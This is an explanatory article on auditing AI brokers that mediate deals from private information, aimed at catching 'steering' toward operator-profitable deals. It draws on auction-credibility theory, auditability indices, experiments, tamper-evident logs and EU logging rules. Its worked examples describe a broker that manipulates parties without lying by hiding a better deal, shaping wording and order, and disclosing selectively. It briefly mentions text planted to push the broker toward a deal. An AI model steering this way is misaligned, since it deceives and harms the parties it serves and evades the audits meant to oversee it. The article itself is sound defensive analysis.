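# Auditing AI brokers for steering: logs, counterfactual menus and replay tests

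## What an AI broker does and what counts as steering

An AI broker is an AI system that takes in private information from two or more parties and proposes deals to them. The parties might be two companies settling a supply contract, or former business partners dividing up a firm. Each tells the broker what it wants and what it could not accept, which it would rarely tell the other side, and the broker looks for an agreement that suits everyone. Human brokers and mediators have long done this work, but AI could make it affordable for far more people. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Coasean Singularity* that AI agents lower the costs of searching, communicating, contracting and finding out what people want.

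The company or public body that runs the broker, called the operator, may earn more from some deals than from others, for example through a commission or a stake in a firm that one of the deals would hire. The broker can then steer the parties, which means moving them toward the deals that earn the operator more. It can do this without lying, because it decides which deals the parties see, how it describes those deals and what it tells each side. Steering is hard to detect because only the broker knows what both sides said, which is also why the broker is useful.

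Researchers have done little testing of AI brokers that serve two sides. Much of the relevant evidence comes from neighbouring fields, such as auction theory, audits of human brokers, and studies of AI systems that shop or book travel for one person.

### The work, step by step

An AI broker sits between the parties to a negotiation. This is one of four positions for AI that Jared Curhan of MIT and Jonathan Gratch of Vanderbilt University distinguish, as summarised in MIT Sloan's *4 seats AI can occupy at the negotiating table*. In the other three, the AI is in front of a party, beside it or behind it.

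The broker starts by asking each party separately what it wants, which of those wishes matter most, and what it will get if it accepts no offer. The party judges every offer against that last answer, called its no-deal outcome. For example, a seller with another buyer waiting at $90,000 has no reason to take $85,000.

The broker then searches the possible deals. Even a contract with only five open terms and four possible settings for each allows 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations, far more than any party will read, so the broker picks a few for the menu. It describes the menu to each party and adds whatever it decides to disclose about the deals, the other party or its own interests. The parties accept, refuse or ask for changes. The broker relays their answers and revises its proposals until the parties agree or someone ends the negotiation.

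Confidentiality makes some of this selection unavoidable. If the broker showed B every possible deal along with A's valuation of each, B would learn exactly how far it could push A. A good broker therefore withholds information routinely, so there is always a possible innocent explanation for a deal missing from the menu.

### What exists so far

The fullest public description of such a system is still a sketch from the research organisation Forethought. *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (February 2026) introduced a series of proposals for near-term AI tools, including automated negotiation through trusted neutral systems that work from confidential information. In the longer version, *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, each person has an AI delegate. The delegates communicate with a neutral mediator, which receives private information without leaking it, searches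 for deals that all sides will think well of, and proposes them. A trusted third party would run the mediator, or, where the stakes are higher, cryptography and published code would secure it.

Forethought acknowledges that the security needed for high-stakes uses does not exist yet, and the first trials it suggests are on the scale of setting an office thermostat. Another obstacle is theoretical, since parties will sometimes do better by misrepresenting their position to the mediator. *Single-Sample Bilateral Trade with a Broker* (Hajiaghayi, Peng and Shin, 2026) starts from the classic result on this problem, published by Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite in 1983. When a buyer and a seller each know privately what an item is worth to them, no mechanism can make every worthwhile trade happen while also keeping participation attractive, making honest reports each side's best choice, and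 requiring no subsidy. Even a perfectly neutral broker will therefore miss some good deals if it is designed to get honest answers, so a missed deal does not by itself show that anything is wrong.

In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Seb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, imagines personal AI advocates settling disputes over traffic, noise and building. One example is a bargaining club for homeowners who face a developer. Each owner privately enters the lowest payment they would accept, and software turns those figures into one take-it-or-leave-it offer. The software is a broker whose menu has only one option, and no owner can redo the calculation because the other owners' figures are private.

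Two experiments from 2026 tested parts of a broker's job on people. In one, *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026), 164 people played the seller in a dispute over a basketball jersey, with refunds, bad reviews and apologies at stake. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the buyer. Each pair had either no mediator, a novice human mediator, or an AI mediator built from two GPT-5 models. Both kinds of mediator could see how much each side cared about each issue and could step in after any message. The AI used 38% of those opportunities to suggest a trade-off, and the humans used 7%.

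It is less clear that the suggestions helped. In disputes with a lot of room for mutual gain, pairs with an AI mediator seemed to earn more points in total, but the result falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). Disputes ended in a walk-out 47% of the time with the AI and 58% with a human, which is not a significant difference. The human mediators were also novices recruited online, and trained mediators might well have done better. The study does show that a language model acting as mediator readily proposes terms, which the novices mostly did not do. Proposing terms gives a mediator more influence over the result than only keeping the conversation civil.

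The other experiment concerns the questions at the start. In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, Bergen and Kraus (2026) had 38 students prepare for a dispute among roommates over chores, quiet hours and guests. Twenty talked to an AI system and eighteen to a professional mediator, for eight to ten minutes. The AI system then predicted the students' preferences with a root-mean-square error of 0.61, against 0.95 for the mediators. It spoke to only one roommate and knew nothing about the other two, so the study didn't test whether it could find deals. But the result suggests that after a short conversation, an AI broker may know what a party wants better than a human mediator would. A broker needs that knowledge to serve the party well or to work out how little the party will settle for.

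Neither experiment gave the AI a stake in the outcome.

### Where the operator's interest can get in

An operator's interest can affect the result at every stage of this work, starting with the questions. If the broker never asks B about delivery dates, it will never find the deal in which B accepts a lower price for faster delivery. Questions can also change what a party thinks it wants. In Bergen and Kraus's experiment, 36.6% of the AI's messages contained affirming content, about twice the rate of the human mediators. Students who had talked to the AI rated the disputed issues as slightly more important than before (by 0.20 on a five-point scale), while those who had talked to a human rated them as less important (by 0.36). The study cannot show that the affirmation caused the increase. But after some changes to the prompts, only 16.8% of the AI's messages to a new group of students contained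 affirmation, and in a commercial broker the operator would write the prompts. An operator that wanted concessions from B but not from A could have the broker encourage A and challenge B.

Search is the least visible stage. A broker can search thoroughly for deals that pay its operator and only briefly for others, then truthfully report that it found nothing better.

A broker that sets the menu controls which options the parties have. Madmon and Tennenholtz (2026), in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, study how a well-meaning mediator could influence companies that are choosing which AI agents to deploy. The simplest way is to remove options. In one of their examples, two companies each end up with a payoff of 3.90. When the mediator forbids one software tool, their total payoff rises from 7.80 to 8.47, as intended. The first company's payoff rises to 4.62,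 but the second's falls to 3.85. A mediator trying to benefit only the first company could forbid the same tool.

Wording and order matter even when the menu is complete. *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) tested AI shopping agents in simulated online stores and, in one trial, moved a single inferior product into a sponsored slot near the top of the results. Before the move, the agents looked at the product in 45 of 60 runs and never bought it. Afterwards, they looked at it in all 60 and bought it in 48, although the product and its price had not changed. The test had no broker between shop and buyer, but it bears on Forethought's design, in which an AI delegate would read the menu on a party's behalf. Having people read the menu themselves would be no safer, since they often fail to notice when an AI system's wording favours a sponsor.

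Disclosures give the broker a different kind of power, because it can tell each party something different. In another of Madmon and Tennenholtz's examples, two companies must choose the same communication format for their negotiating agents. If both choose free-form language, the first earns 5 and the second 3. The payoffs are reversed if both choose a structured format, and each loses 2 if they choose differently. A mediator tosses a fair coin and privately recommends the same format to both. Each company does best to comply, since it expects the other to comply too, and over time each averages 4. If the mediator instead uses a loaded coin and recommends free-form language nine times in ten, it is still in each company's interest to follow every recommendation, but the first now averages 4.8 and the second 3.2.

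The broker's last decision is when to stop. It can keep looking for improvements while the deal on the table is one its operator dislikes, then announce that time is short once a deal the operator prefers comes up. The settings behind such decisions can be very simple. In Hale and Gratch's system, a small model rated from one to ten whether the mediator should step in, and any score above seven triggered a message. An operator could change that threshold for some cases and not for others.

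### Five deals

In a small example, parties A and B ask a broker for a deal, and five deals are possible. Each number is a party's gain over its no-deal outcome, which counts as 0, and the unit could be thousands of dollars. The broker's operator earns a fee if the parties choose D2, perhaps because D2 is the only deal that uses a delivery firm the operator owns.

| Deal | A gains | B gains | Does the operator profit? | Does the broker show it? |
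|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 6 | 6 | No | No |
| D2 | 8 | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| D3 | 4 | 8 | No | No |
| D4 | 5 | 5 | No | No |
| D5 | 9 | 2 | No | Yes |

The broker finds all five deals but shows only D2 and D5, so neither party learns that D1 was possible. A slightly prefers D5, but D5 would give B only 2, compared with 4 under D2, so A gives way and they settle on D2. Including D5 helps the operator because it makes D2 look like a concession from A.

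The complaint against the broker is that it denied B the chance to ask for D1 because of the operator's fee. This doesn't mean that D1 was the right answer. If the broker had shown all five deals, A and B might not have chosen D1, since A would have argued for D5 or D2 and B for D3, and different rules of fairness favour different deals.

Three common safeguards would all fail to prevent this. The first, consent, protects a party only from a deal worse than walking away. Both parties agreed freely, and both are better off than they would have been with no deal. But all five deals give both parties more than 0, so the broker could have picked any of them and still passed the consent test.

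A check for truthfulness also fails here. The broker correctly told B that D2 would bring it 4 and D5 would bring it 2. It could also have said, truthfully, "There is no other deal that you would both prefer to this one," and B would probably hear that as a reason to stop looking. To catch the broker in a lie, B would have to ask whether any deal gave it more than 4, and it has no particular reason to ask. Even then, the broker could decline to answer by saying that it must protect A's confidences.

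That leaves efficiency, in the economist's sense that no other deal would make one party better off without making the other worse off. D2 qualifies, because every alternative that gives B more gives A less. D1, D3 and even D5 also qualify. Only D4, the harmless even split of 5 and 5, fails, because D1 gives both parties more. An auditor who relied on efficiency would therefore flag a broker that had clumsily proposed D4 and clear the one that hid D1. Comparing total gains does not help either, because D1, D2 and D3 all add up to 12.

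### Steering as a counterfactual

All of these checks apply to the deal itself, but the problem is in how the parties reached it. A definition of steering therefore has to compare the broker's proposal with the one it would have made if it and its operator had no interest of their own in the result.

The closest published model comes from advertising. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, define commercial influence on an AI system's answers as a difference between two probabilities: the probability that the system recommends a product when someone has intervened in how it generates answers, minus the probability when nobody has, for the same user in the same situation. Carried over to a broker, the amount of steering toward a deal d is

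S(d) = P(parties reach d | interest present) − P(parties reach d | interest absent),

with everything about the parties held fixed. If A and B would reach D2 in 90% of runs with the operator's fee in play and in 20% without it, the steering toward D2 is 70 percentage points. The probabilities are needed because a language model can give different answers to the same input, so a single run that ends in D2 proves little.

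"Everything about the parties" has to mean what they want and know, including what the broker never asked about. Otherwise a broker could steer by asking questions that produce a slanted set of answers, and avoid the charge of steering by handling those answers impeccably.

The definition excludes several things that resemble steering, including plain error. If a broker omits D1 because its search was poor, the menu would have been just as bad without the fee. B loses as much as it would from steering, but the remedy is a better broker. The distinction is less clear if the operator discovers the fault, sees that it brings in fees and leaves it alone. The operator's interest then affects the menu, since an operator with nothing to gain would presumably have fixed the fault.

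A broker is also not steering when it follows a criterion it has declared, such as maximising the smaller of the two gains or taking a cut of every trade. Such rules affect which deal the parties reach, but the parties can anticipate this and go elsewhere. Hajiaghayi and colleagues analyse a broker that openly quotes one price to the buyer and a lower one to the seller and keeps the difference. If it quotes 9 to the buyer and 5 to the seller, a buyer who values the item at 8 and a seller who values it at 6 will not trade, although both could have gained. The loss can be large, since the simple pricing rule in their paper guarantees only 7/24 of the greatest possible gains from trade when both valuations are drawn from the same distribution, while a comparable rule without a profit-taking broker guarantees half. An open interest may well harm the parties more than a hidden one. "Steering"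 refers to the concealment, however large or small the harm. For the same reason, a declaration should count only if a party could work out from it how the menu might change. B would not have known to ask about D1 from a statement such as "We may receive fees from some partners."

The last exclusion is harmless tie-breaking. Two versions of D1 might each give both parties 6 and differ only in which of two equally good firms delivers the goods. The operator can then choose its own firm without either party losing anything, so it makes sense to treat the two versions as one deal. The exception needs to be limited to deals that are tied for each party. Otherwise, an operator could argue that D1, D2 and D3 are also tied because each creates a total of 12, and pick the one it prefers even if B gets 4 instead of 6.

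The definition also excludes influence by outsiders, because the platform isn't responsible for it. Qiu and Mei separate influence that the platform sells or exercises for itself from influence by outsiders who exploit the system without the platform's cooperation. For example, A could plant text in the broker's documents that pushes the broker toward D5. B would then have good reason to complain about the broker's security, rather than about steering.

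The hard part of the definition is the phrase "interest absent". Li and colleagues could give it an exact meaning because they built their marketplaces themselves. They ran each shopping task twice with the same request, products and prices, once with all eight of the store's steering mechanisms off and once with all of them on. Agents from five model families bought the best product for the user in 78.6% of runs with the mechanisms off and in 17.3% with them on. Since only the presentation differed, steering accounts for the gap of 61.3 points. Auditing a broker is harder in two ways. Each shopping task had one right answer, but A and B want different things, so an auditor would have to compare the whole spread of deals reached with and without the interest. The researchers could also turn the steering off, which an auditor may not be able to do. If an operator has written "prefer deals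 that use our delivery firm" into the broker's instructions, deleting that line shows fairly well how the broker would act without the interest. But if the preference came from training that rewarded the model for fee income, there is no line to delete, and a version of the broker without the interest may never have existed.

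## What the parties can detect by themselves

Each party to a brokered deal has a record of what it told the broker, what the broker told it, and what it got. Economists have studied how much cheating can occur while all such records look correct. Most of their work is about auctions and school admissions, in which an auctioneer or an education authority collects private information from many people and announces a result. It applies to AI brokers only by analogy, but the analogy is fairly close because an auctioneer who takes bids in private, like a broker, is the only one who hears from everybody.

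### Innocent explanations

*Credible Auctions* (Akbarpour and Li, 2020) describes an auctioneer who telephones bidders one at a time, telling each one something and offering him a choice of replies. After enough calls, she decides who wins and what the winner pays. She has promised to follow certain rules, but the calls are private, so each bidder knows only what was said in his own calls, whether he won and how much he paid.

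Suppose she breaks the rules. What a bidder observes still has an innocent explanation if he could have observed the same thing under the rules, given some possible wishes on the part of the other bidders. The explanation has to be possible, but it doesn't have to be true. A safe deviation is a way of breaking the rules that leaves every bidder with an innocent explanation in every case that could come up. In symbols, let θ stand for everyone's private information, S for following the rules, S′ for the deviation and oᵢ for everything that bidder i observes. S′ is safe if, for every bidder i and every θ, the other bidders could have had some other information θ′₋ᵢ such that

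oᵢ(S′, θ) = oᵢ(S, (θᵢ, θ′₋ᵢ)).

A mechanism is credible if no safe deviation would pay the auctioneer more, on average, than keeping her promise. Credibility therefore depends on what she wants as well as on which deviations are safe.

In one of Akbarpour and Li's examples, a middleman deals with one seller and one buyer. The seller names a price, the middleman passes it on, and if the buyer accepts, the middleman takes a 10% commission. Say the seller asks for 100. Under the rules, the buyer would pay 100, the middleman would keep 10 and the seller would receive 90. But the middleman can quote 120 instead and, if the buyer accepts, keep the extra 20 as well as the commission.

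Both records look correct. The seller asked for 100 and received 90, as the rules require. The buyer paid the 120 that the middleman quoted, which a seller could well have asked for. These explanations contradict each other, but the definition allows a separate one for each party because nobody compares them. The deviation is safe even when it fails. A buyer willing to pay at most 110 would refuse, and the seller, hearing only that the buyer said no, would conclude that 100 was too much. The seller would have no sign that the middleman's greed had lost them the sale.

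### Which auctions police themselves

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. This makes honest bidding safe, because a bidder's own bid decides whether he wins but doesn't affect the price he pays. The rule also makes it easy for the auctioneer to cheat. If the two highest bids are 100 and 60, she can charge the winner 99, and he will assume that somebody bid 99.

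Akbarpour and Li quote a Connecticut auctioneer who admitted to doing much the same. He had charged a trusting elderly customer his full bid on every lot, even when the next bid was considerably lower. The objection came from the auctioneer's wife, who ran the business with him. They also cite trade-press reports from 2017 that some online advertising exchanges raised their minimum prices after the bids had come in. According to those reports, the practice persisted because publishers and advertisers each had only part of the data and would have had to compare records to detect it.

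In a first-price auction, the winner pays his own bid, so he would notice if he were charged any other price. The auctioneer could still give the item to a lower bidder, but she would earn less. The auction is therefore credible if she only wants revenue from the sale, but not if she also collects a fee when a particular bidder wins. She could then pass over the highest bidder, who would assume that someone had bid more, and the favoured winner would have no reason to complain. An AI broker's operator may well have a similar interest, in which case the first-price rule would not protect against steering.

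In an ascending auction, the auctioneer asks the bidders whether they will pay a certain price, then a slightly higher one, until only one is left, who pays the current price. She never finds out how much more he would have paid. She can invent rival bids to raise the price, but each one risks making him quit and leaving her with no sale. Akbarpour and Li show that if the auctioneer has set the best reserve price (the lowest price at which she will sell), inventing bids isn't worth that risk. If her reserve is below that level, she would profit from inventing bids until the price reached the best reserve.

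| Auction | One round of sealed bids? | Is honest bidding always best? | Credible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | Yes | No | Yes |
| Second-price | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ascending | No | Yes | Yes |

The table illustrates what Akbarpour and Li call a trilemma. An auction that maximises the seller's expected revenue can have any two of these properties but not all three. They prove this for auctions of a single item in which only the winner pays and the bidders' valuations are drawn independently from the same distribution.

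A more general result underlies the trilemma. In any credible auction, a bidder who might win without hearing from the auctioneer again already knows exactly what he would pay. Otherwise, the auctioneer could charge him the highest price he would believe. A typical AI broker breaks this condition because it questions both parties first and then works out terms. This resembles a second-price auction, in which bidders reveal everything at once and rely on the auctioneer to use it as promised.

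*Protecting Losers Undermines Auction Credibility* (Nakamura and Okamoto, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that the parties can protect themselves by telling the broker less. A second-price auctioneer doesn't need to know exactly how far the losers' valuations fall below the price, and the losers may want to keep that private for later negotiations. Suppose three bidders value an item at 100, 10 and 1. An auctioneer who starts at 100 and works down can stop at 10, so she never learns that the third bidder's valuation is 1. But she learns the winner's valuation before the price is set, and can charge him 100 instead of 10. He will suppose that a rival also valued the item at 100. If she works upwards instead, she can't overcharge him this way, but she learns that the third bidder drops out after 1.

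Nakamura and Okamoto prove that the conflict is unavoidable when there are at least three bidders and three possible valuations. To protect the losers, the auctioneer's first informative question has to be whether a bidder has the highest possible valuation. A bidder who says yes tells her how high she can push his price. Every procedure that protects the losers therefore has a safe deviation that sometimes raises the seller's revenue and never lowers it.

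Another remedy is to hire an auctioneer with no stake in the result, as the economist William Vickrey suggested in 1961. But Akbarpour and Li point out that real auction houses charge a percentage of the sale price. Much of an auctioneer's effort is hard to specify in a contract, so sellers pay for results, which gives the auctioneer a stake in them. An AI broker doesn't need a commission to work hard, but its operator still needs an income and may charge a fee that depends on the deal.

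### When the operator's interest is private

In Akbarpour and Li's model, the bidders know the auctioneer's goal. Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang (2025) drop that assumption in *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions*. Bidders in their model don't know how much the seller values keeping the item, such as what a house is worth to its present owner. They have informal sales in mind, including house sales in which bidders can hardly check what the broker has told the others.

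In their worked example, there are two bidders, each equally likely to value the item at 1 or 2, and the seller's cost is either 0 or 0.7. If her cost is 0, the best first-price auction lets each bidder offer either 1 or 5/3. If her cost is 0.7, she does better to accept only a bid of 2. A seller with a cost of 0 could follow the rules with the first bidder, who offers 5/3, and then tell the second bidder that the minimum is 2, as a seller with the higher cost would. Half the time he agrees, and she gets 2. Otherwise, she takes the first bidder's 5/3. She averages 11/6, or about 1.83, compared with 1.67 if she had kept to the rules.

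Neither bidder can object, because the first bidder's conversation fits a seller with a low cost and the second's fits a seller with a high one. In this simple example, the seller could avoid the problem by setting a minimum of 2 whatever her cost, which would earn her just as much. But Banchio and colleagues prove that with a continuous range of costs and valuations, no static mechanism (one that calls on each bidder exactly once) can be both credible and optimal for the seller. The ascending auction can still be both, because the seller always prefers to return to the first bidder and let the two compete.

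An operator's private interest seems to give the broker more innocent explanations for a disappointing offer. A party can attribute the offer to the other side's demands or to the operator's costs, but can't check either. If the broker's rules let it consider what each deal costs to arrange, it can tell A that one deal is too expensive and tell B the same about a different one.

Banchio and colleagues propose that the seller announce her minimum price to all bidders at once, so that she can't act as a low-cost seller with one and a high-cost seller with another. They warn that she could still make a private deal with one bidder before the announcement. For a broker, the equivalent would be to declare the operator's interest to both parties in the same words. An honest operator may welcome this obligation, because bidders bid less when they expect a seller to misrepresent her costs, and a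 seller who cannot bind herself ends up worse off.

### How many parties must compare notes

If the seller and the buyer in the middleman example showed each other their receipts, they would immediately find the missing 20. Akbarpour and Li extend their definitions to groups of bidders who share information after the auction. The auctioneer then needs one explanation that fits everything a group has seen, so more sharing never makes it easier for her to cheat. In a second-price auction, however, she can still cheat unless every bidder shares, because she can blame the inflated price on a single bidder who keeps his bid to himself.

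Grigoryan and Möller (2024), in *A Theory of Auditability for Allocation Mechanisms*, turn this idea into a number. They consider a rule φ that assigns a result φ(θ) to the reports θ of N people. A deviation is any other result ω. A group I detects ω if no reports from the people outside the group could have led the rule to give the group's members what they got. The auditability index for those reports is

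#φ(θ) = max over all ω ≠ φ(θ) of min { |I| : I detects ω }.

The minimum is the size of the smallest group that can expose a given deviation, and the maximum is that size for the deviation that is hardest to expose. The rule's worst-case index is the highest such value over all possible reports. It ranges from 1 to N, but only very restrictive rules score 1, so 2 is the best score in practice. Unlike credibility, the index does not depend on motive, so it also covers honest mistakes.

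Two common ways of allocating school places are at opposite ends of this scale. Under Immediate Acceptance, each school first admits applicants who listed it first, in order of priority, and those decisions are final. It then considers applicants who listed it second. Under Deferred Acceptance, a school accepts applicants provisionally and can drop one if another with higher priority applies later.

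A case adapted from Grigoryan and Möller's proof shows the difference. Two schools, North and South, have one place each. Maya lists North first and South second, while Omar lists South first and North second. Omar has higher priority at North, and Maya has higher priority at South. Nobody else wants either school, so under both rules Maya should get North and Omar should get South, but the authority gives Maya South and Omar North.

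Under Immediate Acceptance, Maya and Omar can prove something is wrong by comparing their lists. North turned away Maya, who had listed it first, and took Omar, who had listed it second.

Grigoryan and Möller show that under Deferred Acceptance, the same two lists prove nothing. A third applicant, Lena, might have listed North first and East second. If she had higher priority at North than Maya, she would have displaced Maya, who would have gone to South and displaced Omar. Omar would then have gone to North and displaced Lena, who would have ended up at East. Maya and Omar would have seen the same result. Lena actually listed East first, but they can't know that without asking her, and any other applicant could have set off the same displacements, so exposing the swap takes all N applicants. Some departures from Deferred Acceptance can't be detected even if the authority publishes every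 list, every placement and the cutoff scores, as long as applicants' individual priorities stay private.

First-price and second-price auctions differ in the same way. A first-price auction has an index of 2. A winner who is charged the wrong price can detect it alone, and if the wrong bidder wins, that bidder and the highest bidder can prove it together. A second-price auction has an index of N, because any bidder outside the group comparing information could have made the bid that would justify the price. *Auditability in School Choice* (Grigoryan and Möller, 2024) found the same difference between two ways of allocating school places. Serial Dictatorship, in which applicants choose in turn, needs only two people's information, while Top Trading Cycles, in which applicants in effect exchange priorities, can need nearly everyone's.

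Many American school districts have replaced Immediate Acceptance with Deferred Acceptance, probably because Deferred Acceptance makes it safe for parents to list schools in their true order. The second-price auction similarly makes it safe for bidders to bid what the item is worth to them. Both rules are easier on honest participants than the alternatives, but harder for those participants to check.

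The index also matters to outside auditors. Exposing a departure from Immediate Acceptance takes two particular applicants' files, so an auditor who sees a random 90% of the files has about an 81% chance (0.9²) of seeing both. The same auditor could not expose the worst departures from Deferred Acceptance, even with 99% of the files.

With two clients, N is 2. If the broker had promised a definite rule that depended only on their reports, A and B could always expose a departure from it by pooling everything they told the broker and everything they got from it. But they would have to show each other the information they hired the broker to keep apart.

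Chicago's public schools illustrate how many departures from procedure can build up when nobody combines the records. The Chicago Board of Education Office of Inspector General's *Annual Report* (2019) describes an audit of more than 18,200 admissions to elementary schools outside the pupils' neighbourhoods in 2016–17. Nearly 6,900 admissions failed the audit, usually because the school had bypassed the central admissions office, and 93% of the 421 schools had at least one failure. WTTW News' *CPS Watchdog* (2018) reported that the principal of one overcrowded school had enrolled nine children from outside its area, including four of her own.

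Some of the failures may have been paperwork errors rather than favouritism, and several principals said they had never been trained in the rules. But a family on a waiting list could not tell whether the child who got the place had been admitted through the lottery or outside it. The scale of the problem became clear only when the enrolment office checked every such admission at the inspector general's request. Individuals do sometimes catch mistakes. Grigoryan and Möller mention a 2020 case in Boston in which a student's tutor, rather than the school district's internal audit, discovered that an error had kept many students from applying to the city's selective schools.

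Parties who use a broker repeatedly may also be able to detect steering statistically. Akbarpour and Li note that advertisers, who bid in the same auctions repeatedly, could look for signs of cheating in the pattern of prices. Companies that use the same AI broker every week might notice how often their deals involve the operator's delivery firm. Business partners dividing up a firm will probably use a broker only once, so they would have no pattern to examine.

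### A broker without a precise rule

In all of these cases, a rule specified exactly what the result should have been. The middleman had promised to pass on the seller's price, and Chicago's principals had admissions rules, though these were scattered across several documents. Both credibility and the auditability index depend on having such a rule, because without one nobody can tell which results could have happened honestly.

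An AI broker that works in free-form conversation may promise only to look for a deal that suits both sides. That promise is so loose that almost any menu has an innocent explanation. The variability of language models makes steering still harder to detect. When the rules involve chance, Akbarpour and Li count a deviation as safe if what each bidder observes could have resulted from following the rules honestly. Similarly, a model that sometimes overlooks good deals when behaving honestly can leave one out on purpose, and nobody will be able to tell from a single case. A party could refuse to disclose anything until the broker declares a rule, but this works only if the broker can state one.

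*Very Credible Auction* (Sornwanee, 2026) considers people who talk informally to a digital platform without knowing how it will use what they say. In that setting, even a first-price auction does not protect them. Suppose two bidders each value an item at somewhere between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely. The usual strategy is to bid half of one's valuation, so the platform can infer from a bid of 40 that the item is worth 80 to the bidder. If the platform is not bound by its rules, it can ignore the bid and offer him the item at 80, perhaps later and under another name. He has no good reason to refuse, but his gain falls from 40 to zero.

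Sornwanee shows that when a single customer expects this, the price is always 50, whatever the customer says. The platform can't gain from the conversation, because a customer who sees the danger won't tell it anything useful. Parties who are equally wary of an AI broker might also keep their wishes to themselves, and then the broker could not find them good deals even if it tried.

### What A and B find out

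In the five-deal example, the broker left D1 (worth 6 to each party) off the menu, and A and B settled on D2, which earned the operator a fee. Suppose A and B meet afterwards and compare everything the broker sent them.

| Deal on the menu | A's gain | B's gain |
|---|---|---|
| D2 | 8 | 4 |
| D5 | 9 | 2 |

By comparing notes, A and B can confirm that they saw the same menu and that the broker described both deals correctly. They can also see that both deals favour A, which might make B suspicious. This check would have caught a cruder broker, for example one that falsely told A that B insisted on D2, but this broker told no such lies. The table looks the same as it would if D2 and D5 had been the only deals worth showing, and neither party's notes contain anything about D1 or the fee.

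A and B could go further and tell each other everything they told the broker about their wishes. If D1 is a combination of terms that they both know about, a computer could then find it. But B would learn that A could have accepted a gain of 4, as in D3, and A would learn that B could have accepted 2. Either could use that against the other the next time they negotiate. Finding D1 also would not show whether the broker had hidden it or missed it.

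B would need A's help for any of this. A has no reason to give it, because A gets 8 from D2 and would get only 6 from D1.

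## Recording proposals and disclosures

A and B compared notes but learned nothing about D1, the deal that the broker found and left off the menu. Any trace of it would be on the operator's computers. An outside auditor could look for it in a log of the broker's work, provided that the log records the right things and the operator can't change it without being detected.

### What to log

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a logging system for AI agents that edit files, query databases and delegate work to one another. For each action, the system records what the model proposed, which rules the software checked, whether a person approved, what actually ran and what changed as a result. It also records the documents the model drew on, the software versions and any other agent that requested the action. The researchers had in mind incidents such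 as a deleted database, in which people argue about who did what.

A broker often steers by not proposing certain deals, so an auditor would also need a list of the deals the broker considered and rejected, and a record of what the operator would have earned from each one.

| What to record | What an auditor could learn in the five-deal example | Who else could hold a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to each party, and its answers | Whether the broker asked B about everything that mattered | That party |
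| Every message to each party | Whether A and B saw the same menu in the same words | That party |
| Deals considered, with estimated gains and reasons for rejection | That the broker found D1 and dropped it | Nobody |
| Tool calls, with inputs and results | How hard the broker looked for deals that pay no fee | The tool's provider |
| Model version, instructions and random seed | Whether the instructions mention the delivery firm | The model's supplier, if that isn't the operator |
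| The operator's income from each deal | That only D2 pays a fee | The operator's accountants |

The random seed is a number that determines the model's random choices. Together with the model version, the instructions and the parties' inputs, it lets an auditor try to repeat the run, although the result may still vary. The income figures should come from the operator's contracts and cover every deal, including those that nobody saw. They should be kept in a separate file that the model can't read, because the broker could use its operator's fees to steer the parties.

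Separate fields make a log much easier to search. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted a failure in a simulated log and looked for the safety check involved. A text search of an ordinary log returned 79 matches, only one of them correct, while a search by field returned only the right entry. They wrote the queries themselves, so investigators of a real incident might see a smaller difference. Processing time and storage are unlikely to be obstacles, as the full system took about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, though a broker's log would be bulkier because it would contain whole conversations.

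### What the law requires

In the European Union, the main duty to keep such records is in the AI Act, and it doesn't apply yet. The text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page requires high-risk AI systems to be able to automatically record events relevant to spotting risks and monitoring the system in use, throughout the system's lifetime. Article 12 sets minimum contents for the logs only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Companies that use high-risk systems will have to keep the logs for at least six months, according to ComplexDiscovery's *When the agent becomes a witness*.

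In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring tools, and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products. A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

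Many AI brokers would probably fall outside the duty. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes some systems for alternative dispute resolution, but not the negotiation of ordinary supply contracts.

The technical detail is to come from standards. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI logging, went to its final ballot on 28 August 2026. A European standard, prEN 18229-1, builds on it. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that the European standard is the one meant to give companies that follow it a legal presumption of compliance with the AI Act. prEN 18229-1 was still awaiting approval at the end of September 2026.

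Neither standard seems designed to detect steering. The draft that ISO/IEC (2025) circulated for comment lists the events that should trigger a log entry, including software errors, unusual inputs, possible attacks, user requests and their outcomes. It has no heading for options that the system rejected or for the provider's financial interests. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German engineering association, lists mostly information about faults (error codes, severity, retries and recovery steps), but a broker can steer without producing an error.

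### How later edits come to light

An operator facing a complaint has a reason to alter its log. The usual protection relies on a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a short fingerprint. Changing one character produces a completely different fingerprint, and with a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same fingerprint.

In a hash chain, each entry contains the fingerprint of the entry before it. If eᵢ is entry number i and H is the hash function, then

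prevᵢ = H(eᵢ₋₁).

Suppose entry 40 records that the broker considered D1, and the operator rewrites that entry after B complains. Entry 41 still contains the fingerprint of the original entry 40, so an auditor who recalculates the fingerprint will find a mismatch. The operator can change entry 41 to match, but this changes its own fingerprint, so entry 42 no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log.

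A computer can redo all of those entries in moments. *AuditWeave* (2026), which describes another logging system, acknowledges that whoever controls the storage could recompute the entire chain. A party outside the operator's control therefore has to hold a recent fingerprint. The holder could be a time-stamping service, which signs the fingerprint and the date, or a public register that accepts additions but no deletions.

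Bindschaedler and colleagues favour a public blockchain when organisations in a dispute have not agreed in advance whom to trust. A and B chose their broker together, so they could choose a time-stamping service at the same time. The broker could also send both the latest fingerprint after each round. If the operator kept one log to show A and another to show B, A and B could discover this by comparing fingerprints, without revealing anything about their wishes.

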